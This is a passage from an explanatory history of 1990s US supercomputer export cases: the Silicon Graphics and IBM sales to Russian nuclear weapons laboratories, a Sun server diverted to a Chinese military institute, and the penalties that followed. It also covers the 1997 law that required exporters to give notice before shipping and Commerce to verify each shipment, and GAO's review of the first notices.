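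If this is right, two of the four servers were under the 2,000 MTOPS threshold when they arrived and needed a license only because of the laboratory's weapons work. The January upgrades would not have changed any of the ratings, because the formula does not include memory.

How much the laboratory gained is less certain. Mikhailov's claim of a tenfold improvement had obvious publicity value. GAO thought it unlikely that Russian weapons laboratories already had anything above about 3,500 MTOPS, and said their real capability might be considerably lower. If the laboratory's best earlier machine rated 3,500 MTOPS, the cluster was less than three times as powerful. A tenfold gain would mean that the earlier machine rated about 900 MTOPS.

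The Energy Department gave the subcommittee a low estimate of the laboratory's gain in computing power. Milhollin objected that the department had assumed the laboratory would link nearly all its desktop computers, and said that some of the department's own experts had estimated a thirtyfold to hundredfold gain. He also accused the department of a conflict of interest, because Silicon Graphics supplied computers for the American stockpile program.

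### Where the computers went

No public account describes an American official seeing the four servers. Early in 1997 Commerce said Russia had offered full cooperation, and investigators planned to go there to interview people and collect documents. That October *US inquiry into supercomputers*, in The Irish Times, quoted State Department spokesman James Rubin as saying only that "we believe" American computers were at the two laboratories.

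The United States had demanded the computers back, but in the same month a compromise seemed close. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Seek Compromise Over Disputed Computers*, Mikhailov suggested moving all of them, including the four from Silicon Graphics, to non-military sites in Russia, where they would run under American monitoring. Rubin said Washington could accept a move to civilian use.

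By March 1998 the investigation had stalled. At the U.S. Department of State's *Daily Press Briefing* (1998), a reporter asked about a newspaper story that the embassy in Moscow had described Russian obstruction. The spokesman called the story "generally accurate". Disarmament Diplomacy's *Russia Rejects Call for Supercomputer Inquiry* (1998) quoted him as saying that the attempt to get Russian cooperation "did not succeed".

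The two governments reached an agreement in September 1999, but Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* described it as covering the IBM machines at Arzamas-16 and did not mention Chelyabinsk-70. The four servers there may have stayed in place until they wore out. Sergei Solodovnik, a Moscow researcher, had predicted in 1997 that they would not last long if the sale proved illegal, because spare parts would be hard to get.

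### The settlement of January 2003

Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty to two felony charges more than six years after the sale. In January 2003, the Bureau of Industry and Security (formerly BXA) announced that the company would pay $1 million in criminal fines and $182,000 in civil penalties. The total was a little under twice the price of the computers. The case did not depend on inspecting the machines, because the company admitted the exports.

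The bureau called the $182,000 the maximum the regulations allowed. Its charging letters had alleged 19 violations, with maximum penalties of $10,000 each before late October 1996 and $11,000 each afterward, for a total of $204,000. The $22,000 difference equals two violations at the higher rate, so the settlement probably left two out.

Milhollin had wanted the government to suspend the company's export privileges for six months to a year. The settlement denied those privileges for three years, but only for Russia, and the bureau suspended the denial as long as the company committed no further violations there. For the same three years, Silicon Graphics needed written consent to use License Exception CTP for Russia or to repair a computer for a Russian military or nuclear user.

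The civil charges also covered exports to buyers other than Chelyabinsk-70. Nine concerned processors for Israel's Ministry of Defense, and others concerned computers that the company sent to the United Arab Emirates and Qatar without the required notice. The bureau brought no charge over the 1996 sale to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the case did not settle whether the Academy was a civilian buyer. The only charge about China concerned a different computer, exported in October 1998.

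## IBM and the Arzamas-16 weapons laboratory

In early October 1996, trucks delivered 16 IBM computers to Arzamas-16, the weapons laboratory in the closed city of Sarov. IBM's Moscow subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia, had sold them through a Russian intermediary without a license, and it sold a seventeenth the same way a few months later. When the 16 arrived, IBM was still waiting for a decision on its application for a license to sell the laboratory a different computer.

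### A refused license and a second deal

The subsidiary began negotiating with Arzamas-16 in early 1995, according to the Justice Department statement reprinted in USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998). A Russian company, Jet InfoSystems, acted as the laboratory's agent. The subsidiary knew that the laboratory did research on nuclear explosives. At first IBM followed the rules, and in February 1996 it asked the Commerce Department for permission to sell the laboratory an RS/6000 computer, the Model 9076-304, also called the SP2. IBM planned to ship the machine from Germany, which required a German license as well. In May the German government told IBM it would not approve the export.

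At about the same time, the subsidiary opened separate talks with Ofort, a Russian affiliate of Jet, about a network of smaller RS/6000 computers joined by a high-speed switch. The subsidiary arranged for laboratory employees to see such a network in operation at a Japanese government facility. In September it sold Ofort 16 computers, two switches and related hardware and software for about $1.5 million, knowing that they would go to Arzamas-16. An IBM facility in Europe sent the equipment to a freight forwarder in the Netherlands, and from there it went to Russia by road.

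Amanda DeBusk, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, later said that the subsidiary had asked for a license, been turned down, and then tried to hide its sales. Her account fits the dates only if she meant the German refusal, because Commerce did not tell IBM until mid-October that it would not grant the American license. By then the 16 computers had left for the laboratory.

In November 1996 an employee of the subsidiary helped install them. That month Ofort ordered another computer, a Model 9076-308, for about $600,000. It went through the same Dutch freight forwarder and left the Netherlands by truck in February 1997, a few weeks after Mikhailov's press conference about the American computers. Judging by its model number, it belonged to the same series as the SP2 that Germany and the United States had declined to approve.

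### What the subsidiary told headquarters

The subsidiary told IBM's headquarters that the machines were for oil field research, according to court papers described in *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998). Prosecutors said the parent company had done nothing wrong.

The paperwork also concealed the destination. Arms Control Today, citing a New York Times report, wrote in 1997 that Ofort had declared a Russian software firm called Pangea as the end user. Jet partly owned both Pangea and Ofort. An export office would have learned very little from Pangea's name alone, but by tracing the firm's ownership it would have found Jet, the agent in the deal that was still before the Commerce Department.

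In its guilty plea, IBM's subsidiary admitted knowing that both shipments were bound for Arzamas-16. Silicon Graphics, by contrast, had denied knowing who its customer was. IBM's subsidiary also admitted that it had "reason to believe" the laboratory would use the computers, directly or indirectly, in work on nuclear explosive devices, from research and design to testing and maintenance. Prosecutors therefore did not have to show what the laboratory ran on the machines.

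### From one machine to sixteen

Mikhailov spoke of only one IBM computer in January 1997. Diamond described it as a $7 million system that a European middleman had reportedly supplied. American officials told the Risk Report that they had not worked out how it reached Arzamas-16, and IBM's Washington office said it knew of no such sale. In February another ministry official also spoke of one IBM computer, bought through a series of European middlemen.

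Only one IBM computer at the laboratory was publicly known until October 27, 1997, when the New York Times reported that the laboratory had 16 and that a federal grand jury was examining IBM's role. According to the Jamestown Foundation's summary of the article, IBM plants in Germany had built the computers, which went by air to Amsterdam and then overland to Russia. American officials were worried that the laboratory could link them into one much more powerful machine.

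The laboratory had planned to link the computers from the start. It had sent staff to Japan to look at a linked network, and its order included the switches. The linking may also explain why the two counts differ. Sixteen computers on a fast switch can work on one problem together, and Arms Control Today listed them that October as a single RS/6000 with 16 processors. Mikhailov may have been counting the same way, although he may also have preferred to mention fewer machines.

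His ministry also gave a speed of 10,000 MTOPS, and Arms Control Today was still repeating that figure in 1999 as what the computers were believed to reach. It deserves some caution. If the switch was fast enough for the export rules to combine the machines, and each counts as one element of value P, then

10,000 = P × (1 + 15 × 0.75) = P × 12.25

and P comes to about 816 MTOPS. That is two thirds more than the estimate of 490 for each processor in the Silicon Graphics computer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The IBM processors may have been that fast, but the figure originated with a minister who was advertising his purchase. His price is also hard to reconcile with the court case, in which the subsidiary received $2.1 million for all 17 computers. The middlemen could have added a large markup.

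John Pike, a defense analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, told Miller that the RS/6000s were powerful but nowhere near the best supercomputers, which sold for up to $50 million. On the figures above, each of the 16 on its own was well below the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, but selling a computer of any speed to a weapons laboratory required a license.

Both governments responded publicly to the Times report. Rubin, the State Department spokesman, said the computers were "at locations precisely where we did not want them to be", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversy Over Russia Supercomputer Purchase* (1997). He warned that the United States would tighten export controls on Russia if it refused to cooperate. Georgy Kaurov, a spokesman for Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, replied that the ministry had bought the equipment through the usual channels and had not broken American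 export controls. IBM's spokesman, Fred McNeese, told the Associated Press that the company was trying to locate and recover any computers shipped to Russia (*Computer Sale to Russia Weapons Lab Is Probed*, 1997). IBM had ended its relationship with an overseas reseller that would not help.

### The guilty plea of July 1998

On July 31, 1998, IBM East Europe/Asia pleaded guilty in federal court in Washington to 17 counts of violating export law. Judge Norma Holloway Johnson imposed the maximum criminal fine of $8.5 million, or $500,000 a count. The Commerce Department added the maximum civil penalty of $171,000. Together the penalties were about four times what the subsidiary had earned from the sales.

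The civil penalty of $171,000 equals 16 violations at the old maximum of $10,000 plus one at the later maximum of $11,000. This suggests that the government reached its total of 17 by counting one violation for each computer, 16 that left in the autumn of 1996 and one that left in February 1997.

The government also denied the subsidiary export privileges for two years, but suspended the denial, so the subsidiary could go on selling computers in Russia. During those two years, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998), it could not deal with nuclear or military customers without the bureau's permission. It also could not use License Exception CTP and had to apply to Commerce for a license for high-performance computer sales that the company had previously been able to judge for itself.

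IBM expressed regret and said it had tightened its internal controls abroad. Officials believed that neither IBM nor any of its subsidiaries had pleaded guilty to a crime before.

### Russia kept the computers

The plea did not bring the machines back. Eric Dubelier, who prosecuted the case, told Miller that Russia had refused repeated diplomatic requests to return them, and that the laboratory was so far behind the United States that any computers were valuable to it. A Russian embassy spokesman said his government believed it had acquired the computers legally but was willing to discuss returning them. American officials, including Vice President Al Gore, had raised the matter without result.

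According to Arms Control Today's *IBM Fined $8.67 Million for Supercomputer Sale*, Russia refused to return the 16 computers and claimed not to know where the remaining IBM machine was. The same magazine had reported in October 1997 that nobody knew where an IBM SP2 was. This was probably the seventeenth computer, since the seventeenth's model number belongs to the SP2 series and Ofort had ordered it separately. The settlement that followed covered the 16 computers whose location both sides agreed on. No official explained why the seventeenth was left out, but the most likely reason is that Russia never acknowledged having it. The Justice Department had said only that the computer left the Netherlands on a truck consigned to Arzamas-16, so there is no public confirmation that it arrived.

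### The Open Computing Center in Sarov

Mikhailov had offered in 1997 to move the computers and run them under American monitoring. He made the offer in an informal conversation with Energy Secretary Federico Peña at an International Atomic Energy Agency conference in Vienna. Reaching an agreement took almost two years, and by then both men had left office.

On September 30, 1999, Peña's successor, Bill Richardson, announced that the 16 computers had moved from the weapons laboratory to a civilian "open computing center", also in Sarov. The center was part of the Nuclear Cities Initiative, an American program begun in September 1998 to create civilian jobs for weapons scientists in Russia's closed cities. The program could operate only in the cities' municipal areas, not in the secret institutes.

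According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), the Russian ministry agreed to take the computers apart and move them to the center, and in exchange the US Energy Department agreed to help fund the center. By the end of 2000 the department had spent about $1.2 million on it, nearly as much as Ofort had paid for the 16 machines. The spending included computers, site preparation and contracts with the staff.

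Published accounts of the deal do not mention the monitoring that Mikhailov had offered. Neither Arms Control Today's report on the move nor GAO's account of the exchange describes a right for Americans to inspect the computers. Richardson's department presented the center as a source of jobs in software and engineering. Its press release at the end of his trip, which appears in USIS Washington File's *Energy's Richardson on U.S.-Russia Nuclear Safety Partnership* (1999), did not mention the IBM case. The agreement itself may contain inspection terms that these accounts left out.

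A formal right to inspect would have been hard to ask for. A Russian deputy minister told GAO that some officials in his government saw the whole program as a way for the United States to get weapons data. *Helping Russia Downsize Its Nuclear Complex*, the report of a Princeton conference, describes a letter in which the member of parliament for the Sarov district demanded an end to cooperation with the United States. Russia also turned down some American requests to visit its nuclear cities.

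Americans did visit the center. Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, gave it research contracts, and Richardson toured it in August 2000, when it had 100 employees, according to Washington File's *Richardson Tours Converted Former Russian Weapons Plant* (2000). The Russian ministry complained that 200 American specialists had visited Sarov and two other cities for the program in 1999. These visitors could have noticed if the computers had disappeared, but they were there to create jobs, and nobody reported that any of them examined the machines' logs or programs.

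GAO's auditors visited Sarov and published the fullest later account of the center in May 2001. The center's work included modeling for the oil and gas industry, which was similar to the false end use that IBM's subsidiary had given its headquarters. But the center's director told GAO that his part-time employees also worked on weapons at the design institute, which still paid them salaries. The people who might use the computers therefore included some whom the export controls had been meant to stop from using them. A scientist could have run a weapons calculation at the center, although there is no evidence that anyone did. GAO was reviewing the jobs program and did not report whether the 16 computers were still in use or whether anyone checked what was run on them.

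## The Sun server found at a Chinese military institute

In February 1997, Sun Microsystems, a California maker of workstations and servers, shipped a server to Hong Kong without a license. It had sold the server through a Hong Kong reseller called Automated Systems. By late March the server was in Changsha, in southern China, at an institute that taught missile and rocket development. Unlike the computers in Russia, it was returned to the United States.

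The final recipient named in the American charges was the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, which the Bureau of Industry and Security also identified as the National University of Defense Technology. Milhollin testified in 1997 that the People's Liberation Army ran the institute and that it did research and training in advanced weapons systems.

### A sale that turned on the customer

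The server was a 14-processor E5000, rated at about 2,700 MTOPS. At that speed Sun needed a license only for a military or proliferation end user on the mainland, so the companies could make the sale look legal just by naming a different customer.

The server may originally have had a different buyer. The main narrative account is in *High Performance Computers* (1999), a chapter of the Cox Report, which a House select committee wrote about China's acquisition of American technology. According to the chapter, Automated Systems sold the server on December 26, 1996, to a "PRC Scientific Institute" under the Chinese Academy of Sciences that specialized in parallel computing. The Changsha institute became the buyer at some point before delivery. The chapter does not explain who arranged the change.

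In its charging letters, the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) alleged that two Sun subsidiaries in Hong Kong, Sun Microsystems California Ltd. and Sun Microsystems China Ltd., had conspired with Automated Systems from December 1996 to get the server to a military user without a license. It also alleged that they had lied about the user to hide this. The settlements left out the conspiracy charges, so no judge decided whether the companies had planned the diversion or had gone along with a late change of buyer.

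### Five descriptions of the same customer

Between December 1996 and July 1997, the companies gave five descriptions of where the server was going or what it was for.

| Date | Who gave the description, and to whom | User or destination | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 26, 1996 | Automated Systems, in its sale | PRC Scientific Institute | Not published |
| February 6, 1997 | Sun's freight forwarder, to the US government | Automated Systems' warehouse, Hong Kong | Not published |
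| March 31, 1997 | Sun's Hong Kong subsidiaries, to Commerce | "China Scientific Inst. (P.R.C.)" | "city electricity" |
| June 1997 | Automated Systems, to Sun | Changsha institute, as a college under the Ministry of Education | Teaching, research and some outside projects |
| July 23, 1997 | Sun, to Commerce, under subpoena | Not published | "Electricity City", altered from "Education Only" |

The February entry comes from the Shipper's Export Declaration, a government form that lists a shipment's final recipient and destination country. Panalpina, a freight forwarder, filled it in as Sun's agent. The bureau charged Sun with making two false statements on the form, one about the warehouse and one about the country.

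The March 31 statement was also false, but it placed the user in mainland China, which contradicted the export declaration Sun's agent had filed less than two months earlier. Anyone who compared the two would have had reason to ask more questions, although no official has said the case began that way. The statement reached Commerce about twelve days after Automated Systems had forwarded the server to Changsha.

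By June the reseller was naming the real recipient, but it told Sun that it had understood the institute to be an educational one in "Wuhan Province". Wuhan is a city, the capital of Hubei Province, and Changsha is the capital of Hunan, the province to the south. In a charging letter of July 2001, the Bureau of Export Administration alleged that Automated Systems knew, or had reason to know, that the server needed a license to go to this user.

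On July 14 the bureau's enforcement office subpoenaed Sun for documents about the export. One was a Non-Proliferation Compliance Letter, which recorded the declared end use. Before Sun handed it over, an employee changed the use from "Education Only" to "Electricity City". The charging letter does not name the employee or give a motive. The employee most likely made the change because the original contradicted the end use of "city electricity" given on March 31. The change cannot have been meant to hide the server's location, which the press had reported three weeks earlier.

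The original wording was also closer to the truth. The institute did teach, and the problem was whose students it taught, so a letter with the words "Education Only" would probably have passed an exporter's screening.

### How investigators found it

No American went to Changsha to look for the server, as far as the published accounts show. China did not yet allow such visits. Investigators seem to have worked from company records and inquiries.

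At the time, Commerce was collecting transaction details from every American company it had identified as a maker or exporter of HPCs. The Bureau of Export Administration testified in November 1997 that the makers had listed 1,437 systems exported between January 1996 and March 1997, 47 of them to China. The false statement of March 31 may have been part of this exercise or of an inquiry that grew out of it. Frank Deliberti, a senior Commerce enforcement official, then learned of the sale and asked the embassy in Beijing about the Changsha institute. He told Sun what he learned, and Sun began trying to get its computer back. None of the accounts establishes whether Deliberti first heard the institute's name from Sun, the reseller or someone else.

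American officials had determined the server's location by June, about three months after it arrived, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Is China Diverting High Technology to US Foes?* The article places the institute 800 miles from Beijing.

Reinsch, the Under Secretary of Commerce, told the New York Times that the incident "shows that the system works" because existing safeguards had detected the diversion. The Washington Examiner opinion item *Guess Who's Misusing a Computer?* (1997) replied that the administration had looked into it only because congressional committees had asked it to. The item gives no evidence for this, but the bureau's testimony is somewhat consistent with the claim, since the witness mentioned having already shared the export statistics with the committee.

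Officials found the server fairly quickly, as Reinsch said, but the safeguards at the time of sale had failed. Sun was supposed to judge whether its customer was military, and the export declaration was supposed to show the true destination. The discovery depended on officials reviewing past shipments and on someone eventually naming Changsha.

### China's answers and the return of the server

The commercial officer at the American embassy asked his contacts at China's Ministry of Foreign Trade and Economic Cooperation (MOFTEC) about the institute. The ministry first denied that the institute had any military affiliation. It later called him to say that the actual buyer was the Yuanwang Corporation and that Sun had known about Yuanwang's military ties. The corporation reportedly belonged to the Commission on Science, Technology, and Industry for National Defense, the government body for military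 research and production.

The ministry added that the end-use statements Sun had received through its reseller were entirely fictitious and that the Changsha institute did not exist. The 2003 settlement, however, gives a street address for the institute. The ministry may have been checking an English name that the university seldom used, but in its second account it still said the military had the server.

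Secretary of State Madeleine Albright raised the matter with Foreign Minister Qian Qichen when they met in Hong Kong around the start of July. The South China Morning Post's *Research threat as US cracks down on technology exports* reported that she complained about the Sun computer and called it a breach of an export license, although no license existed. At the State Department briefing on July 2, spokesman Nick Burns gave a milder account, saying she had raised supercomputers at the end of the meeting without discussing particular cases. He also called the speed of the computers in question "quite low". When a reporter asked whether the United States wanted to inspect the site, Burns gave no direct answer but said Washington expected full cooperation.

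China first responded publicly the next day. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Denies Military Use of Supercomputers*, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Tang Guoqiang called press reports of diversion a "fabrication". He said China had bought large computers through normal channels for weather forecasting, earthquake protection and research.

On 12 September the State Department announced that China now wanted permission to return the server. Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Returns Supercomputer, Adopts New Rules in Advance of Summit* (1997) quoted the spokesman, James Foley, as saying that China had "viewed this as a legal transaction" but understood American concerns. Foley also praised China's rapid response. In the Cox Report's less flattering account, MOFTEC maintained that the Chinese government would not help recover the computer and had merely helped two private parties clear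 up a misunderstanding.

Both could be true if Beijing wanted the server gone without admitting that a state institution had done anything wrong. It had reason to want the matter closed, because President Jiang Zemin was about to meet President Clinton. China was also thought to be seeking to activate a dormant 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States.

The server returned on November 6, according to the Cox Report, or November 9, according to the Commerce testimony. It had been in Changsha for about seven and a half months. The institute could no longer use the machine, but it kept any results it had already calculated. None of the published accounts describes anyone examining the server for traces of what it had run.

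### The price of the diversion

Commerce took until July 2001 to charge the reseller and until January 2002 to charge Sun. Associated Press' *Feds Fault Sun Microsystems Exports* reported that Sun disclosed the charges to investors in a regulatory filing and said it was in settlement talks. The cases ended in December 2003, almost seven years after the export. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports and Failure to Comply* (2003) announced that Sun and its two subsidiaries would pay $291,000 and Automated Systems $22,000.

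Only a small part of that money was for the Changsha charges. Every company paid the $11,000 maximum on each one that remained in its settlement.

| Company | Changsha charges brought | Changsha charges settled | Penalty for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Microsystems, Inc. | 4 | 3 | $33,000 |
| Sun Microsystems California Ltd. | 3 | 1 | $11,000 |
| Sun Microsystems China Ltd. | 3 | 1 | $11,000 |
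| Automated Systems | 2 | 2 | $22,000 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | $77,000 |

The dropped charges included those over the conspiracy and the "city electricity" statement. The charge over the altered letter remained, and Sun paid $11,000 for it, the same amount as for each of its paperwork failures on later exports.

Most of Sun's fine was for those later failures. Sun settled 24 charges for $264,000. Two of them concerned servers sold to the Egyptian Army. Another 19, worth $209,000, concerned computers and upgrades that Sun had exported under licenses in 1998 and 1999. It had failed to send Commerce copies of shipping documents, named intermediaries as the final recipients, and shipped upgrades to Colombia and Venezuela without being able to confirm that they reached the approved users. One charge concerned a 2,062-MTOPS computer for China. Sun held a license for it but told the government that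 none was required. The remaining $5,000 of the fine came from a separate settlement over documents missing from a licensed export to Syria.

Sun paid over six times as much for mishandling licensed exports as for sending an unlicensed computer to a military institute and altering evidence about it. The law set the same maximum penalty for each violation, so the total depended on how many violations the government could count.

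The charging letters do not give the server's price. Exported HPCs averaged about $546,000 in 1996 and early 1997, according to Commerce figures. If this server cost about that much, the $77,000 the four companies paid over the diversion was about a seventh of its price. IBM's subsidiary and Silicon Graphics had each paid more than their computers sold for, but both had pleaded guilty to crimes, while Sun and Automated Systems neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

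Sun Microsystems California, one of the Hong Kong subsidiaries, had paid more for a lesser offense. It settled an earlier case for $30,000 over 1993 shipments to China that violated export licenses. The Bureau of Export Administration noted that those computers were among the personal computers and low-level workstations it stopped controlling in December 1993.

The order barred Sun from taking part in any export under the regulations for a year, which would have stopped much of its foreign business. The bureau suspended this ban on condition that Sun committed no further violation. For a year, however, Sun, its two subsidiaries and Automated Systems still needed written permission to deal with the institute, even to repair a computer. Automated Systems also had to report on all its sales of American computers and parts to mainland China during that year.

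### Four other exports in the Cox Report

The Cox Report lists four other companies that Commerce investigated over computers sent to China.

| Company | Export | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New World Transtechnology, Texas | Controlled computers to a nuclear equipment factory in August 1992, and an attempt to send another through Hong Kong that October | Guilty plea in December 1996, $10,000 fine and $600 assessment |
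| Compaq, Texas | Computer equipment to several countries, including China, on three occasions in 1992 and 1993 | $55,000 civil penalty in April 1997 |
| Digital Creations, New Jersey | A Digital Equipment Corporation computer | Guilty plea in December 1994, $800,000 fine in June 1997 |
| Lansing Technologies, New York | A vector processor and a data acquisition system in 1992 | Guilty plea in June 1997, no sentence listed |

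The penalties had little to do with how sensitive the buyer was. The company that supplied a nuclear equipment factory paid $10,600, while Digital Creations, whose buyer the report does not name, paid about 75 times as much. The report does not give the speeds of these machines, so they may have been far slower than the Sun server. All the dated exports took place before the January 1996 rule, and the companies shipped without the licenses they needed.

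The report does not explain how any of the four violations was discovered. An American check in China cannot have exposed them, because all four cases had reached a plea or penalty a year before China allowed the first check. In New World Transtechnology's case, the October charge was for an attempt, which suggests that someone stopped that computer on its way and that the inquiry may have led back to the August shipment. The entries for Compaq, Digital Creations and Lansing Technologies contain no similar clue.

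## The 1997 law requiring notice and a check for every computer

While the Sun server was in Changsha, Congress was replacing the rule that let sellers decide whether a customer was civilian. The new requirements were sections 1211 to 1215 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, the annual law on defense policy and spending, which President Clinton signed on November 18, 1997, less than two weeks after the server came back. Exporters now had to notify the government before shipping a fast computer to a Tier 3 country, and the Commerce Department had to visit the machine afterward.

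### From a license to a notice

In April 1997, Milhollin asked a House subcommittee to require a license for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS going to Tier 3. Floyd Spence, the Republican chairman of the House National Security Committee, and Ron Dellums, its senior Democrat, sponsored an amendment along those lines. The House passed it on June 19 by 332 votes to 88, according to Diamond in *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers*. The Senate rejected a similar amendment from Thad Cochran and Richard Durbin and voted 72 to 17, according to Diamond, for a substitute by Rod Grams of Minnesota that left the rules unchanged and ordered a GAO study.

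The two chambers disagreed about who should judge the buyer. Supporters of the House version argued that companies lacked the intelligence information to do it, but Reinsch told senators in June that companies had "not had a lot of difficulty" telling military buyers from others. On June 30 his department published a list of 13 organizations in China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia that exporters should treat as military-related. Before that month it had publicly identified only two.

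The final text was a compromise in which the exporter gave notice and needed a license only if an agency objected. The administration still fought it. The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*, which traces the provision to the group's own testimony, reports that Vice President Gore, the national security adviser and the budget director all contacted key members of Congress. Clinton signed the law despite two earlier veto threats. Two days later, Reinsch said, "We didn't support it, but we will implement it faithfully."

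### What the five sections required

Section 1211 required anyone proposing to export a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country to notify the Secretary of Commerce, who had 24 hours to pass the notice on to the Secretaries of Defense, Energy and State and the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Any of the five officials could object in writing within ten days, and a single objection made a license necessary. If none objected, the law authorized the export.

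Under the same section, the President could raise the 2,000 level only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The administration had asked for a wait of 30 to 60 days. The report had to cover whether other countries sold computers in the range he wanted to exempt, every significant military use of such machines, and the effect of those uses on national security.

Removing a country from Tier 3 required a report and took 120 days. The law did not allow the removal of nuclear-weapon states outside NATO, which meant Russia and China. Nor did it allow the removal of countries that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and whose ratification was required for the test ban treaty to take effect, which meant India, Israel and Pakistan. Apart from any removals, the law used the Tier 3 list as it stood on June 10, 1997. The list that the Commerce Department published with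 its new rule included Afghanistan, Andorra, Estonia, Vanuatu and Yemen.

Section 1213 required the Secretary of Commerce to "conduct post-shipment verification of each digital computer" above 2,000 MTOPS exported to Tier 3 on or after the date of enactment, with or without a license. Each year he had to send Congress a list of these exports, with each one's destination, date, intended user and use, and the result of the check. He also had to explain in detail why any computer had not been checked. The section set no deadline for a verification visit and no penalty for failing to make one.

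The law also did not cover the computers that had prompted it, because they were exported before it was enacted. Commerce therefore had no duty under section 1213 to visit the machines at Chelyabinsk-70 and Arzamas-16. In the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, a bracketed editor's note to the section wrongly gives the date of enactment as November 18, 1998. The note in the section before it gives the correct year, 1997, and GAO and Commerce both counted from that year.

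The other three sections were shorter.

- Section 1212 gave the President 60 days to report every export above 2,000 MTOPS to any country since January 25, 1996, with the maker, the speed and the buyer. For Tier 3 he also had to say whether the buyer did military or weapons work.
- Section 1214 ordered a GAO study of the risks of selling computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to Tier 3. It also told Commerce to set up a way for exporters to ask about a doubtful customer.
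- Section 1215 listed the four congressional committees that would receive the reports.

### One server through the procedure

Reinsch maintained that the law could not be applied until his department issued regulations. The Bureau of Export Administration issued them in *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998), which took effect on February 3, 1998. Computers exported between November and February therefore needed a check but no notice.

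For example, an American company selling a 4,000-MTOPS server to a Chinese telephone company would have had to apply for a license directly if it knew that the buyer did military or weapons work. Otherwise, it could give notice by filling in the bureau's ordinary license application form and marking the type of application as "Other". The bureau estimated that completing the form this way took 52.5 minutes.

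The bureau registers the completed form on Monday, March 2, 1998. By the next day it has sent the notice to the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which have nine days to object. In an ordinary license case, officials can pause the deadline while they ask for more information or send someone to check the buyer, but they cannot do so here. An official who still has doubts about the telephone company on March 12 must either object or allow the server to be exported.

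If no agency objects, the seller can call the department's automated telephone line on March 13 and hear that it may ship. Within 30 days of the export, it must send the bureau a signed report with the user's address and a contact person, the carrier, the waybill number and the model or serial numbers. An inspector would start from this report. Even after clearance, the seller still needs a license if it knows that the server is really for the army.

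Suppose instead that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objects because its officials think Chinese telecommunications companies have close ties to the military, which could use the server to help command its forces. The notice becomes a license application and gets a new number. The bureau asks the seller who will install the server and who will be able to use it remotely. The seller has 30 days to answer, but the customer sends the seller no information, so the bureau returns the application without action.

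That blocks the sale, though the seller can apply again once it has the answers. It can also offer the telephone company a server below 2,000 MTOPS, which needs no notice. Some real exporters did this in the same position.

The procedure also covered upgrades, so a company had to give notice before exporting parts that it knew would take an existing computer in Tier 3 above 2,000 MTOPS. For example, it had to give notice before exporting an eleventh processor that it knew was for a ten-processor Sun E5000 in Tier 3.

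### The first 938 notices

GAO reviewed the results in September 1999. From February 3, 1998 to March 19, 1999, exporters submitted 938 notices. The agencies cleared 828 and objected to 101, and Commerce returned nine because they were incomplete or the export already required a license.

| Destination | Notices | Cleared | License required | Approved | Denied | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
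| China | 503 | 442 | 59 | 9 | 3 | 47 |
| Israel | 95 | 82 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Russia | 94 | 91 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| India | 39 | 18 | 21 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| Saudi Arabia | 22 | 17 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| All others | 185 | 178 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 938 | 828 | 101 | 16 | 6 | 79 |

A few notices concerned countries such as Norway and Belgium, because the middleman was in a Tier 3 country or the computer was on a ship that would enter Tier 3 waters.

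The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected to 59 sales, Defense to 55, State to 14 and Commerce to 3. These add up to more than the 101 sales that drew objections because more than one agency objected to some of them. The Energy Department objected to none, despite its weapons expertise. Commerce explained that an agency often stays silent once another has objected. That may account for some of Energy's silence, but it doesn't explain why Energy raised no objection to the 828 sales to which no other agency objected.

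Agencies made most of their objections because they suspected that the buyer did military or weapons work. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency made 59 objections. Of these, 39 were to exports to China, including 29 to exports to telecommunications companies. The Defense Department had similar concerns about other civilian organizations in China. Agencies objected to exports to India mainly because of the sanctions that followed its nuclear tests in May 1998. Before the tests, they had objected to exports to Indian research institutes and government bodies because these buyers might pass the computers to missile or nuclear programs.

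The State Department objected on human rights and foreign policy grounds to two sales to Chinese public security organizations and one that would have passed through a middleman in Serbia. The Commerce Department thought these grounds went beyond what the White House had told agencies to consider. State replied that the guidance did not rule them out.

Under all 16 approved licenses, the buyer could not pass the computer on without Commerce's permission and had to follow a security safeguard plan, and the exporter had to confirm delivery and installation. The objections thus restored the safeguards that the 1996 rule had removed, but only for a few sales. Commerce denied licenses for Chinese research institutes reportedly doing military or weapons work and for Indian organizations working on missiles.

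The outcome of the 79 returned applications is less clear. In some cases the 30 days ran out, and in others the customer canceled or wanted a faster or slower machine. Commerce had no system for tracking whether exporters applied again and relied on its licensing officers' memories. One officer recalled very few reapplications.

The number of cleared notices is also higher than the number of computers exported, because companies often gave notice before they had closed a deal. Reinsch later estimated that the number of computers shipped was between a quarter and a third of the number of notices.

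### Nine buyers that already had a computer

GAO also compared the objections with its list of computers exported to Tier 3 without a license between January 1996 and September 1997. Nine of the proposed sales were to buyers that already had a computer on that list. Four were in China, four in India and one in Israel. Commerce approved a license for one of these sales and returned the other eight applications.

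Commerce pointed out that the nine cases equaled only 2.61 percent of the earlier unlicensed exports. GAO agreed that the share was small but took the cases as evidence that the process was working, because it had identified suspect buyers.

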